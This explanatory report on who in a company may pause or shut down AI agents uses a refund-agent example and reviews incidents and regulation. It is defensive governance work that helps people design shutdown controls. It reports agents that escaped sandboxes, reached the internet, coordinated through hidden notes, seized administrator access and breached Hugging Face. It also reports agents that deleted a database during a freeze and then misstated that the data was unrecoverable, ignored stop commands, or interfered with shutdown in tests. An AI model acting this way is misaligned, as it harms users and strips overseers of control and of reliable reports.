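A tired duty officer should be able to check the conditions for a stop at three in the morning without knowing the cause of the problem. "A serious malfunction" is a poor condition because people can argue about what counts as serious. Better conditions are a payment above the cap, a second payment for the same order, or a message that sends one customer's details to another. The duty officer also needs a general power to act on anything unexplained that could cost more than a set amount, since nobody can list every fault in advance.

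Software can check some conditions itself. An agent that pays 2,000 refunds a day pays about 14 in an average ten minutes. If the payment system pauses the agent after 60 refunds in ten minutes, a busy evening shouldn't trigger the pause. An agent that started paying 200 refunds a minute would reach the limit in 18 seconds, after paying out at most $3,000 at $50 each. But if the agent pays the wrong customers at its normal speed, this limit won't catch the error, so a person has to.

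The document should allow the duty officer to pause the agent, revoke its access, isolate it or terminate it, and to do the same to other agents that might have the same fault. It shouldn't allow repairs while the agent is still making payments. Knight's staff tried to repair a live system and made the problem worse.

The document should also state that the duty officer needs no permission and that no manager can order a delay. The software has to allow this too. If revoking a login requires a second person to click "approve", the duty officer can't act alone. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window isn't enough, because the agent might misread the message or ignore it. Hemingway (2026), in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*, advises keeping the controls outside the agent's reasoning.

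The CSA's escalation times range from 15 minutes to immediate, and it calls for a kill switch that works within one minute. If the agent is paying 200 wrong refunds of $50 every minute, a one-minute delay costs $10,000 and a 15-minute delay costs $150,000. A 15-minute response therefore suits only slow faults. The company should measure the kill switch's one minute from the decision to shut down to the last payment, including the time taken to find the right screen and log in.

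If nobody answers an alert, the agent should stop, because otherwise a missed call would let it keep running. For a slow fault, the software could call the duty officer first, try the deputies after five minutes, and pause the agent after 15 if none of them has responded. For a fast fault, it should pause the agent first and then start calling.

After a stop, the duty officer should tell the operations director, the risk team, the CTO and the head of customer service, who has to find people to handle the refunds. A short message within 15 minutes is enough if it gives the time, the reason and the number of refunds waiting. A fuller account can follow the next day.

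Finally, the company should promise not to punish anyone for stopping the agent in good faith, even if the stop turns out to be needless. The promise should cover performance reviews, because an employee who expects a bad rating will hesitate as much as one who expects a formal warning.

### When to stop without asking

Suppose the duty officer sees something odd and would need t minutes to get an answer from the operations director. If the fault is real, each minute of waiting costs L. If it isn't, a stop costs C for nothing. Let p be the chance that the harm is real. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × L × t, so it is right to stop without asking when

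p > C / (L × t)

Suppose the payment system has no limit on the number of refunds, and the officer fears that the agent has started paying 200 wrong ones a minute. L is then $10,000 a minute. A needless full stop might cost $20,000, made up of about $11,700 for a week back at Level 1 and the rest for delays and lost customers. If the director takes 30 minutes to answer, the threshold is 20,000 / (10,000 × 30), or about 7%, so the officer should stop the agent even if the alarm is probably false.

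This formula is slightly too favourable to waiting because it counts the cost of the stop even when the fault is real and the company would have had to stop the agent anyway. Counting C only for needless stops gives p > C / (C + L × t), which lowers the threshold to 6.25%. The difference is larger when waiting costs less, so the table below uses the second formula. The table also includes a pause, assuming a needless one costs $500.

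| Suspected fault | Wait for an answer | Threshold for a full stop | Threshold for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong refunds a minute | 30 minutes | 6% | 0.2% |
| 200 wrong refunds a minute | 1 minute | 67% | 5% |
| Every refund wrong, at the normal pace | 30 minutes | 91% | 19% |
| Every refund wrong, at the normal pace | 10 hours | 32% | 1% |

During the day, it makes sense to phone the director before a full stop, because the agent can lose only about $69 a minute at the normal pace. At night, the director may not answer for ten hours, so the case for acting alone is much stronger. Fairly weak evidence justifies a pause in every row, so the company gains a lot from having a cheap way to stop.

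The best argument for asking the director first is that the director may know something the officer doesn't. The company may have recalled a kettle that morning, for example, which would explain the rush of refunds. But the director can explain this just as well while the agent is paused, and the officer can then let it continue. Asking first matters more when a stop is hard to undo.

Few people can estimate p and L during an emergency, so the company should do the calculation beforehand and turn the results into conditions, such as the limit of 60 refunds in ten minutes. Knight could have done the same. At a loss of $10 million a minute, waiting 15 minutes for permission would have cost $150 million. Even if a needless disconnection had cost Knight $10 million, its staff would have been right to disconnect if they saw a 6% chance of a real fault.

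The calculation also shows why the promise not to punish people matters. If an officer stops the agent whenever the chance of harm is 7%, about 13 in 14 of those stops will turn out to be unnecessary. Each was the right decision on the evidence, but a manager who looks only at the results will see someone who keeps shutting the refund desk for no reason. An officer who waits for permission can share the blame with whoever gave it, so staff will wait too long unless the company corrects for this.

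If a borderline alarm comes every month, 11 of the year's 12 stops will probably be needless and will cost about $220,000 in total. The stops are still worth making, but the company should look for a better alarm or a cheaper way to stop the system.

### When stopping does harm

In some workplaces, shutting down an AI system can hurt people. Suppose a hospital uses one to watch patients' readings at night and call a nurse when someone gets worse. If the ward has cut its hourly rounds because of the system, shutting it down could leave a dying patient unnoticed. A bank that shuts down the agent screening its card payments has to let fraud through or decline everyone's cards. To guard against the same danger in trading, the European Commission requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

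In such cases C can be larger than any loss from waiting, and a rule that terminates the system when nobody answers would be dangerous. This is a serious objection to a single off-switch but a weaker one to pre-delegated authority, because the duty officer can have several kinds of stop to choose from.

*ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports advice from Bhakti Pitre, a vice-president at the software company ServiceNow. She says an agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause, but a company should shut down an agent that is allowed to give 10% discounts and starts giving 100% after an attacker plants instructions. She adds that staff need to know which business processes depend on the agent. ServiceNow sells software for this, but the advice is reasonable. The steps for the refund agent could be as follows.

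| Step | What happens | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent takes no new action and its queue waits | Something looks odd and nobody can explain it |
| Revoke access | The agent loses its login to the payment system but can still answer questions | It is making wrong payments |
| Isolate | The agent loses contact with all other systems but keeps running, so that engineers can examine it | Someone may have attacked it, or the fault may spread to other agents |
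| Terminate | The company ends the agent's processes, perhaps losing information about the cause | It keeps acting after a milder step |

The duty officer shouldn't have to try these in order. If money is leaving fast, revoking access at once is safer than testing whether a pause works. The officer also has to decide whether to stop one agent or several. If the fault came from a model update, every agent that uses the model may have it, so the company needs a list of which agents share a model or a login.

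A graded stop can also turn off the dangerous part of a system and keep the useful part. The hospital could leave the alarms on but take away the system's ability to change a drip. The bank could return to simple fixed rules that approve small payments and hold large ones for a person to review. If nobody answers an alert, the default should be the mildest step that reliably prevents the harm. On the ward, that might be to sound a louder alarm and call a second nurse while the monitoring continues.

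A manual fallback has to cover the work the system would have done while it was stopped. Pausing the refund agent for half an hour holds up about 42 refunds, which one employee can clear in less than an hour and a half. Stopping it for a full day holds up 2,000 refunds, which take 67 hours to clear, or more than eight people working for a day. A company that has tested only the half-hour pause doesn't know whether it could handle a full day's stop. If the refund desk already works one day a month without the agent, that day can also serve as the test.

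Testing a shutdown makes people more willing to use the switch. A duty officer who has seen staff manage for a day without the system knows roughly how much disruption to expect, while one who hasn't may fear chaos and wait. If the test shows that the company can't manage without the system, it should restore enough staff or keep an older system ready. Until then, it shouldn't give the system more autonomy, because nobody could safely withdraw that autonomy in an emergency.

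### The shutdown rows for the refund agent

The table below uses the same letters as the promotion and demotion tables and adds a column for the duty officer. In the three rows for stopping the agent, the duty officer and anyone marked R can act alone. The duty officer is Accountable for making sure the stop works and the right people hear about it. Nobody, including the chief executive, can order the duty officer to wait.

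The chair of the review board is Accountable for the rules about who may stop the agent and when, and the board can reject those rules when it sets its yearly loss limits. The head of customer service is Accountable for the manual fallback, because customer service has to do the work manually.

Restarting is deliberately harder than stopping. The duty officer can end a pause if engineers find that the alarm was false, and the agent then keeps its autonomy level. After any other stop, or a pause that revealed a real fault, the agent restarts at Level 1 and needs the approvals listed in the restoration rows to go higher. The chief executive can override a veto on a restart, just as they can override a veto on a promotion.

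| Activity | Engineers | Refund staff | Duty officer | Head of customer service | Operations director | Security team | Risk and compliance | Chair of review board | CTO | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set who may stop the agent, and when | C | C | C | C | C | R | R | A | C | V |
| Pause the agent | R | R | A | R | I | R | R | I | I | – |
| Revoke its access or isolate it | R | I | A | I | I | R | I | I | I | – |
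| Terminate it, or stop several agents | I | I | A | I | I | R | I | I | I | I |
| Run the manual fallback | – | R | I | A | C | – | I | – | I | – |
| End a pause after a false alarm | R | I | A | C | I | C | V | I | I | – |
| Restart at Level 1 | R | C | C | R | C | V | V | I | A | – |
| Test the stops and the fallback | R | R | R | R | I | R | C | I | A | I |

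## Has shutdown authority worked when it was needed?

Companies seldom publish a minute-by-minute account of how they stopped an AI system. The most detailed accounts come from OpenAI, which in 2026 had monitoring and staff on call but was still slow to stop its agents at least twice. OpenAI trains and tests unusually capable models, so its incidents aren't typical of a company that uses AI to handle refunds. But both times, somebody knew about the problem well before anybody stopped the agents, and that delay could happen at any company.

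### Two and a half hours in September

On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training reached a chatbot on the public internet from a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it offline. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the sequence of events from the company's incident report. The table compares these events with the powers OpenAI had described in August.

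| Time from the alert | Event | Who could stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes before | The agent's first question gets through | Nobody, because nobody knew |
| 0 | The monitoring system raises an alert | Software, but the automatic stop fails |
| 3 minutes | A staff member acknowledges the alert | Staff on call |
| 30 minutes | OpenAI's deadline for its most serious alerts | Staff on call, who should pause the run if the deadline applies |
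| About 150 minutes | Staff end the run by hand | Staff on call |

The 30-minute deadline comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before the incident. When OpenAI's monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Press accounts of the September incident don't give the alert's priority. If it was top priority, the run continued for about two hours past the deadline; otherwise, the published deadline didn't apply, even though the agent was on the internet without permission.

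The rule makes three teams responsible for pausing a run but doesn't name a person who must do it. Each team can wait for another, just as two managers can when both have signed a promotion. The rule also doesn't say what a person must do after acknowledging an alert. The missing requirement was that whoever acknowledges an alert must stop the run, unless they can show that the alert is false or a named colleague agrees to take over.

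OpenAI's August technical report on an earlier breach describes work on software that would end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond. This wouldn't have helped in September, when somebody responded within three minutes. Paging software commonly stops calling other people once one person has acknowledged, so the timer for ending the evaluation should keep running until somebody records a decision.

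The refund agent's 15-minute pause has the same weakness. It applies only if nobody responds, so a deputy could tap "acknowledge", do nothing else and leave the agent running. The software should pause the agent after 15 minutes unless someone has recorded why it is safe to continue. If the agent issued 200 wrong $50 refunds a minute, the company would lose $150,000 in 15 minutes and $1.5 million in two and a half hours.

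Staff can have good reasons to hesitate before ending a training run, since doing so may waste expensive computing time and a question to a chatbot does no obvious harm. But they can't tell from the first alert what else the agent will do with its access. Training software normally saves copies of the model as it goes, so staff can pause the run, find out what the agent has been doing and continue from the last copy.

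### Who decided that training could restart?

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and said it had paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model involved won't resume training and that the company plans a new training run to replace it.

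OpenAI set these conditions and ran the tests itself. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, and that the company announced this on 23 October. The article names no outside body that approved the restart.

The tests were more than a formality, since OpenAI could have chosen easier ones if it had only wanted a quick restart. It says in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it restarted.

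It is less clear who had the power to approve the restart. It may have been OpenAI's leadership, as with model releases under the company's Preparedness Framework. But in August, a month before it had to make such a decision, OpenAI listed restart approval among the decision rights it still had to clarify for incidents in which a model misbehaves.

Outside reviewers were also examining OpenAI's systems, but the published conditions didn't include their review. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. According to BNN Bloomberg, they had found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they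 hadn't verified the patches.

An outside check would have delayed the restart, perhaps by weeks, because outsiders need time to learn a complicated system. The agent had reached the internet during internal training, so OpenAI would have a weak argument that restarting such training needs less scrutiny than a public release. As a reasonable compromise, an outside tester could confirm only that the particular gap is closed, and the company could decide everything else.

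The September pause was OpenAI's second. The company first paused AI development over safety after a breach in July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI says its stronger security came at "great cost" and delayed its research. The company's leaders were therefore willing to stop valuable work for days or weeks, but getting one run stopped within half an hour was harder.

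### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. The agents had been leaving notes for one another on an internal system that OpenAI provided for downloading software, and some had reached the internet without permission. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report.

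| Date | Who knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and agents on the internet without permission | The work continued |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to agents that were using the notes in an evaluation | They advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the download system | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
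| 19–20 July | Responders investigated another alert and found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files | They stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

On 27 June, the on-call staff knew what the agents were doing and judged that it could continue. It is unclear from OpenAI's report whether they could have ended the run alone, so the problem may have been their judgment more than a lack of authority. A written condition for stopping the agents would have made the decision easier. Under a rule to stop any agent that reaches the internet without permission, the team in May wouldn't have needed to judge how serious the behaviour was.

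The decision to resume on 7 July was worse informed. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the notes or understand their significance. They knew agents had compromised one system, which their staff had repaired. If they had also known that agents had been sharing methods for weeks, they might have kept the evaluations off, and the breach probably wouldn't have happened that month. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after the restart.

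A decision to let an agent continue is easy to overlook because nothing visibly changes. At the refund desk, the duty officer should be Accountable for every such decision after an alert and should send the risk team a two-line explanation by the next working day. At five alerts a week, this takes a few minutes. Anyone who approves a restart should first read all the recent explanations, because three alerts about the same agent that each look harmless may together justify keeping it off.

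OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focuses on the missed signs. OpenAI also believes that the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but paging someone doesn't stop a run, and earlier detection helps only if the person who receives the alert knows what to do with it. In June, staff received an alert and let the run continue. In September, they acknowledged an alert, and the run went on for more than two hours.

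### When an agent ignores an instruction to stop

Smaller companies have had simpler failures. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. The database held records on more than 1,000 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

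Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said Replit was starting to automatically separate test databases from live ones, and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing any code. Both measures restrict what the agent can change instead of relying on it to hold back. Lemkin had the authority to freeze the work, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had a login that could delete the data.

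In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described being unable to stop an AI agent from her phone. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval, but it began deleting them without approval. It continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to the computer it was working on and end it there. The case involved only one person's inbox, but a refund clerk working from home would have the same problem if sending the agent a message were the only way to stop it.

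These are individual accounts, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deletes a database than one that stops when told to. More reports followed in 2026. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, records that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted several developers' files or whole databases without their authorisation. OpenAI had warned of such risks. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence about any single case, and it can't show how often such deletions happen.

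### How many companies could stop an agent quickly?

A survey offers a rough answer for companies that aren't in the news. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two out of three security leaders couldn't cut off an AI agent in a single move. The survey platform Gather questioned 214 leaders in November 2026 for a company called NewCore. Zorz doesn't explain how Gather chose them, but if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

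The result also depends on what counts as a single move, and Zorz doesn't give the exact wording of the question. A company with a single button that nobody has ever pressed would pass, even though one that needs three steps and takes two minutes would fail. It would be better to ask how many minutes passed between the decision to stop and the agent's last action the last time the company tried a shutdown.

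Companies that gave every agent a named owner were almost three times as likely as others to have a switch that could stop an agent in a single move. Well-organised companies may simply do both, so this doesn't prove that naming an owner leads to a better switch. Many companies with named owners may also still lack the switch. If half of all companies had named owners and a third had the switch, about 50% of those with owners would have it, compared with 17% of the rest.

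NewCore's chief executive uses the results to argue that companies should give each agent its own identity and block any agent without an owner from logging in. The advice is sensible, though it comes from the survey's sponsor.

Security teams can't shut down some agents because they don't know those agents exist. Most of the leaders surveyed were confident that they could list every agent at their company, but six in ten of those had found an unapproved or unknown one in the past year. The survey also suggests that companies let agents do more than their leaders think wise. Half of the leaders named at least one action that they thought should need approval but that agents could take without it.

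*The AI agent kill switch problem* (Livingston, 2026) reports that 41% of organisations say an AI agent has led to a security incident. Some of them may have stopped the agent within seconds, so the figure shouldn't serve as an estimate of how many companies lack a working kill switch.

### What a working switch needs

An AI agent must not be able to reach its own shutdown controls. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool, according to Axios. An agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring tool as well as the system it protects. Some models have also interfered with shutdown or oversight in tests, including o1, an older OpenAI model, according to Futurism. OpenAI now advises companies to assume that models may attack the controls themselves, and to use several independent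 controls.

The control that stops the refund agent belongs in the payment system, under a login the agent has never had. The agent shouldn't be able to read the duty officer's password, edit the payment limits or change who receives alerts. If the same server runs both the agent and the software that stops it, a single fault or attack could disable both.

Each agent also needs its own login. Zorz reports that at most of the companies surveyed, agents can sign in as the person they work for. If the refund agent signs in as the head of customer service, the duty officer can't cut off the agent without also locking out the manager, perhaps during an emergency. Changing the password may not be enough, because software often keeps a temporary pass that stays valid for hours. The company has to cancel those passes too.

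Shutting down an agent must include everything it has created or started. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made, so cancelling the original login wouldn't have been enough. The day before, agents from a different model had used key material left from the earlier attack to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the family of models mainly responsible, but six days later it found another copy and shut that down too.

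If the refund agent can hand work to a fraud-checking agent, stopping the first may leave the second running with half-finished instructions. The company should keep a list of which agents can start others, and the payment system should refuse any request that began with the stopped agent. OpenAI is building tools that let responders halt evaluations by type of task, agent or workload, so they don't have to find each evaluation separately. The company could do something similar by labelling every payment with the agent that first requested it.

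OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, warns that an action may be complete before the monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions. The company should stop sending actions, keep the records and have someone compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. It also shouldn't retry the blocked work automatically. Ordinary business software often retries failed tasks, so it could restart refunds that someone had just stopped.

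The guide also shows that a vendor can stop an agent without the company deciding to. OpenAI's software interface has no general way to resume a conversation that OpenAI's monitoring has stopped. If a conversation is stopped halfway through a batch of refunds, staff need to know which customers the agent has already paid. Alerts from the vendor should therefore go to the duty officer, and the manual fallback should cover a stop that nobody at the company ordered.

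A short delay before each payment would make a late stop more useful. Suppose the payment system holds every refund for ten minutes before sending it to the bank. If the agent starts paying 200 wrong refunds of $50 a minute and the duty officer stops it after ten minutes, all $100,000 is still in the queue and the company can cancel it. Customers who wait days for their money would hardly notice the extra ten minutes.

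Finally, the company has to test the stop, because an untested one may fail when someone needs it, as OpenAI's automatic stop did. Monthly drills are a good start, but they provide few tests. If the tests are independent, 12 successes in a row are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a stop that fails up to 22% of the time. Software can test an automatic stop every night by raising a false alert about a dummy agent and checking that the agent ends. A year of nightly tests without a failure would lower that upper bound to about 0.8%.

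People can't take part in a drill every night, so their drills should cover the hardest conditions. In some drills, engineers should secretly disable the automatic stop on a dummy agent to see whether the duty officer notices that the agent is still running. A second safeguard adds little if it relies on the first, and a duty officer who sees an alert may assume the software has dealt with it and go back to other work.

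### Would containment be better than a kill switch?

Some people think companies rely too much on being able to shut AI systems down. In the opinion piece *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) declares the kill switch dead and favours containment, which means limiting what an AI system can reach. Stan reports that some experts also doubt shutdown would work, because large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to survive the failure of any one part, and a developer may not control all of these centres.

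This second objection is much stronger for developers than for most companies that use their models. A retailer can't switch off a model in somebody else's data centre, but it can stop its refund agent from paying anyone through the company's payment system by cancelling the agent's access. The objection applies to the retailer only if the agent has copied credentials or started work on systems outside its control.

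The July breach supports part of Smith's case. OpenAI stopped the evaluations about a week after its agents had copied Hugging Face's code, and stopping them could not undo the copying. But the agents started in a contained environment, and containment failed before anybody had to consider stopping them. Containment failed again in September, after OpenAI had strengthened it. A company still needs a way to stop an agent that gets past its limits. In September, a person could end the run by hand after both containment and the automatic stop had failed.

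When harm builds up over time, the loss is roughly the harm per minute, which containment limits, multiplied by the number of minutes before someone stops the system. Halving both cuts the loss to a quarter. Each also covers cases the other misses. The refund agent's payment limit stops a sudden flood of payments before a person could react, but a person has to notice and stop wrong payments made at the normal pace. Those would cost roughly $10,000 over two and a half hours.

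A kill switch is least useful when one action does all the damage. An agent can delete a database or email a customer list to a stranger in a moment, and the alert may arrive after it has finished. For such actions, the company should remove the agent's access, require a person's approval or keep a backup that the agent can't touch. An approver should ask how much harm the agent could do with a single action before relying on a kill switch.

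## What do laws and regulators require?

Few laws specify who in a company must approve an agent's autonomy or be able to shut it down. The duties depend first on whether a company is the developer that built an AI system or a deployer that uses one in its own operations, like the retailer with the refund agent. The European Union has binding rules for both, but those on human oversight don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Most other official texts on agents are guidance, which a company can ignore without breaking the law. American politicians have proposed compulsory kill switches for large developers, but none of the proposals has passed.

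Ordinary law already holds companies responsible for the AI systems they deploy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. A retailer could likewise be held liable if its AI agent promised a refund by mistake, however much autonomy the agent had.

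### The EU's rules on oversight and suspension

The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as those that control the safety of a machine, screen job applicants, or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that people can oversee it, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and the way people use it. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

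Halting in a "safe state" requires more than a plain off-switch. If the Act's high-risk rules applied to the refund agent, a button that stopped it midway through a batch and left no record of who had been paid would probably not meet this requirement.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

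The word "authority" rules out some common arrangements, such as assigning oversight to a competent employee who must ask a manager before acting on a fault. But the Act doesn't specify the overseer's job title or rank, or who inside the company orders a suspension. A duty officer with authority delegated in advance would fit Article 26 well. A department head might too, if they can be reached whenever the system is running.

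The Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This rule applies to individual matches and doesn't determine who may raise the system's autonomy.

The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force less than a week earlier and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

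The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because refund decisions aren't on the list. But if the retailer also lets the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent may be assessing creditworthiness, which is on the list. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. The retailer would then be responsible for the design of the stop as well as its use. Anyone who reviews a new tool or task for an agent should therefore check whether it changes the agent's purpose, even if the autonomy level stays the same.

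### Personal responsibility in British finance

British financial regulation comes closest to requiring that a named person be accountable. Under the senior managers regime, a regulator must approve the people in a firm's most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The penalties include fines and bans from the industry.

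No senior manager role covers only AI. At a bank, responsibility for a refund agent would probably fall to the head of operations or the head of the business that uses it, and the bank has to make sure that their statements of responsibilities leave no gap between them. This accountability is stronger than a letter in a RACI table because a failure can end the manager's career. A manager who delegates the work to a vendor or an agent must still supervise it.

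The regime doesn't specify who approves each system. Regulators apply the "reasonable steps" test after something has gone wrong, so managers can't be sure beforehand how much testing is enough. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about AI. Until managers have clear guidance, their best protection is probably a record of the limits they set, the objections they heard and the shutdown tests they ordered.

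British banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital also have to follow the PRA's supervisory statement on model risk, which took effect in May 2024. Under the statement, the board should approve the framework for managing models and set how much model risk the bank will accept. A senior manager must be accountable for the whole framework. The board therefore decides how the bank approves models, but leaves the approval of most individual models to others. The separate rules for algorithmic trading are clearer about powers to shut systems down.

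### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published voluntary guidance specifically for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which covers every industry. The framework divides responsibility among the leaders who set goals and limits, the product teams who build or configure the agent, the security staff and the users. It also recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, and procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline.

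These recommendations would suit the refund desk, but they leave the hardest assignments of responsibility unsettled. "Leaders" could mean the board or the head of customer service, who have very different interests in a promotion. A company that adopts the framework still has to choose one person to make each decision.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk for consultation in November 2025. The draft makes a financial firm's board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Stricter controls would apply to the uses with the highest ratings.

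The third factor, reliance, is closely related to autonomy, because a firm relies more on a system when people check less of its work. A promotion from Level 1 to Level 3 should therefore raise the refund agent's rating even if its code hasn't changed. The draft doesn't require a board vote when a system's rating is high. The central bank's guidelines don't have the force of law, but a firm that disregards them can expect its supervisor to take that into account.

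### American banks have lost their usual reference

For 15 years, American banks used the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It made a bank's board and senior management responsible for the overall framework for managing model risk. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by informed people who are independent of its developers and have enough standing to be heard. Consultants and software vendors often apply the guidance to AI.

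The federal banking agencies replaced that version in April 2026 with revised guidance that doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. A bank that uses a language model to decide refunds therefore can't cite the new guidance as the standard for its agent, and a vendor that advertises compliance with SR 11-7 is referring to guidance that has been withdrawn.

Despite the exclusion, supervisors can still criticise unsafe practices, and banks still have to manage the risks from their suppliers. Effective challenge remains a good reason to give the risk team a veto over promotions, but a bank now has to justify the veto on its merits, since no model risk guidance prescribes it for agents.

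### Guidance from security agencies and NIST

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It advises organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and require human approval for high-impact actions. It says system designers should decide which actions count as high-impact. The agencies expect agents to behave unexpectedly at times, so they prioritise containment and the ability to reverse actions over efficiency.

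This advice is mostly about permissions. It supports capping refunds and giving the agent a separate login, but offers little help in choosing between the head of customer service and the chair of the review board. Leaving designers to choose the approval points also needs some care. An engineer can build the check that holds a $90 refund for approval, but someone responsible for the money should decide whether the threshold is $50 or $500.

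The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), deals more directly with the organisation. It is a voluntary list of outcomes, and four of them bear on autonomy and shutdown:

- Govern 2.1: the organisation documents roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk, and makes them clear to the people involved.
- Govern 2.3: executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems.
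- Govern 1.7: the organisation has processes for retiring AI systems safely.
- Manage 2.4: the organisation has mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use, and has assigned responsibility for using them.

Manage 2.4 covers reducing an agent's autonomy as well as shutting it down in an emergency, because an agent that slowly becomes less accurate is also producing results inconsistent with its intended use. It also requires people to understand their responsibilities, so a company would fall short if its shutdown button worked but the duty officer didn't know it existed.

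NIST's Govern 2.3 refers to executives, so it doesn't show that NIST wants directors to approve agents. Executives can take responsibility by setting the rules for delegation and answering for how well those rules work, without the chief executive having to sign off on every increase in an agent's autonomy.

More detailed guidance on AI agents may follow. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 15 September 2026, would have NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling them (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*).

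### Must the board approve a single system?

None of these texts requires a board to approve the autonomy of an individual AI system. The table sets out what each one assigns.

| Text | Status | Role | Approval | Stop power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training and authority | No level set for autonomy | Overseers can interrupt, deployer must suspend use when a risk appears |
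| UK senior managers regime | Binding on financial firms | A named senior manager for each area | Regulator approves the manager, not the system | None specific to AI |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Voluntary | Leaders, product teams, security staff, users | Human checkpoints for significant actions | Procedures to take an agent offline |
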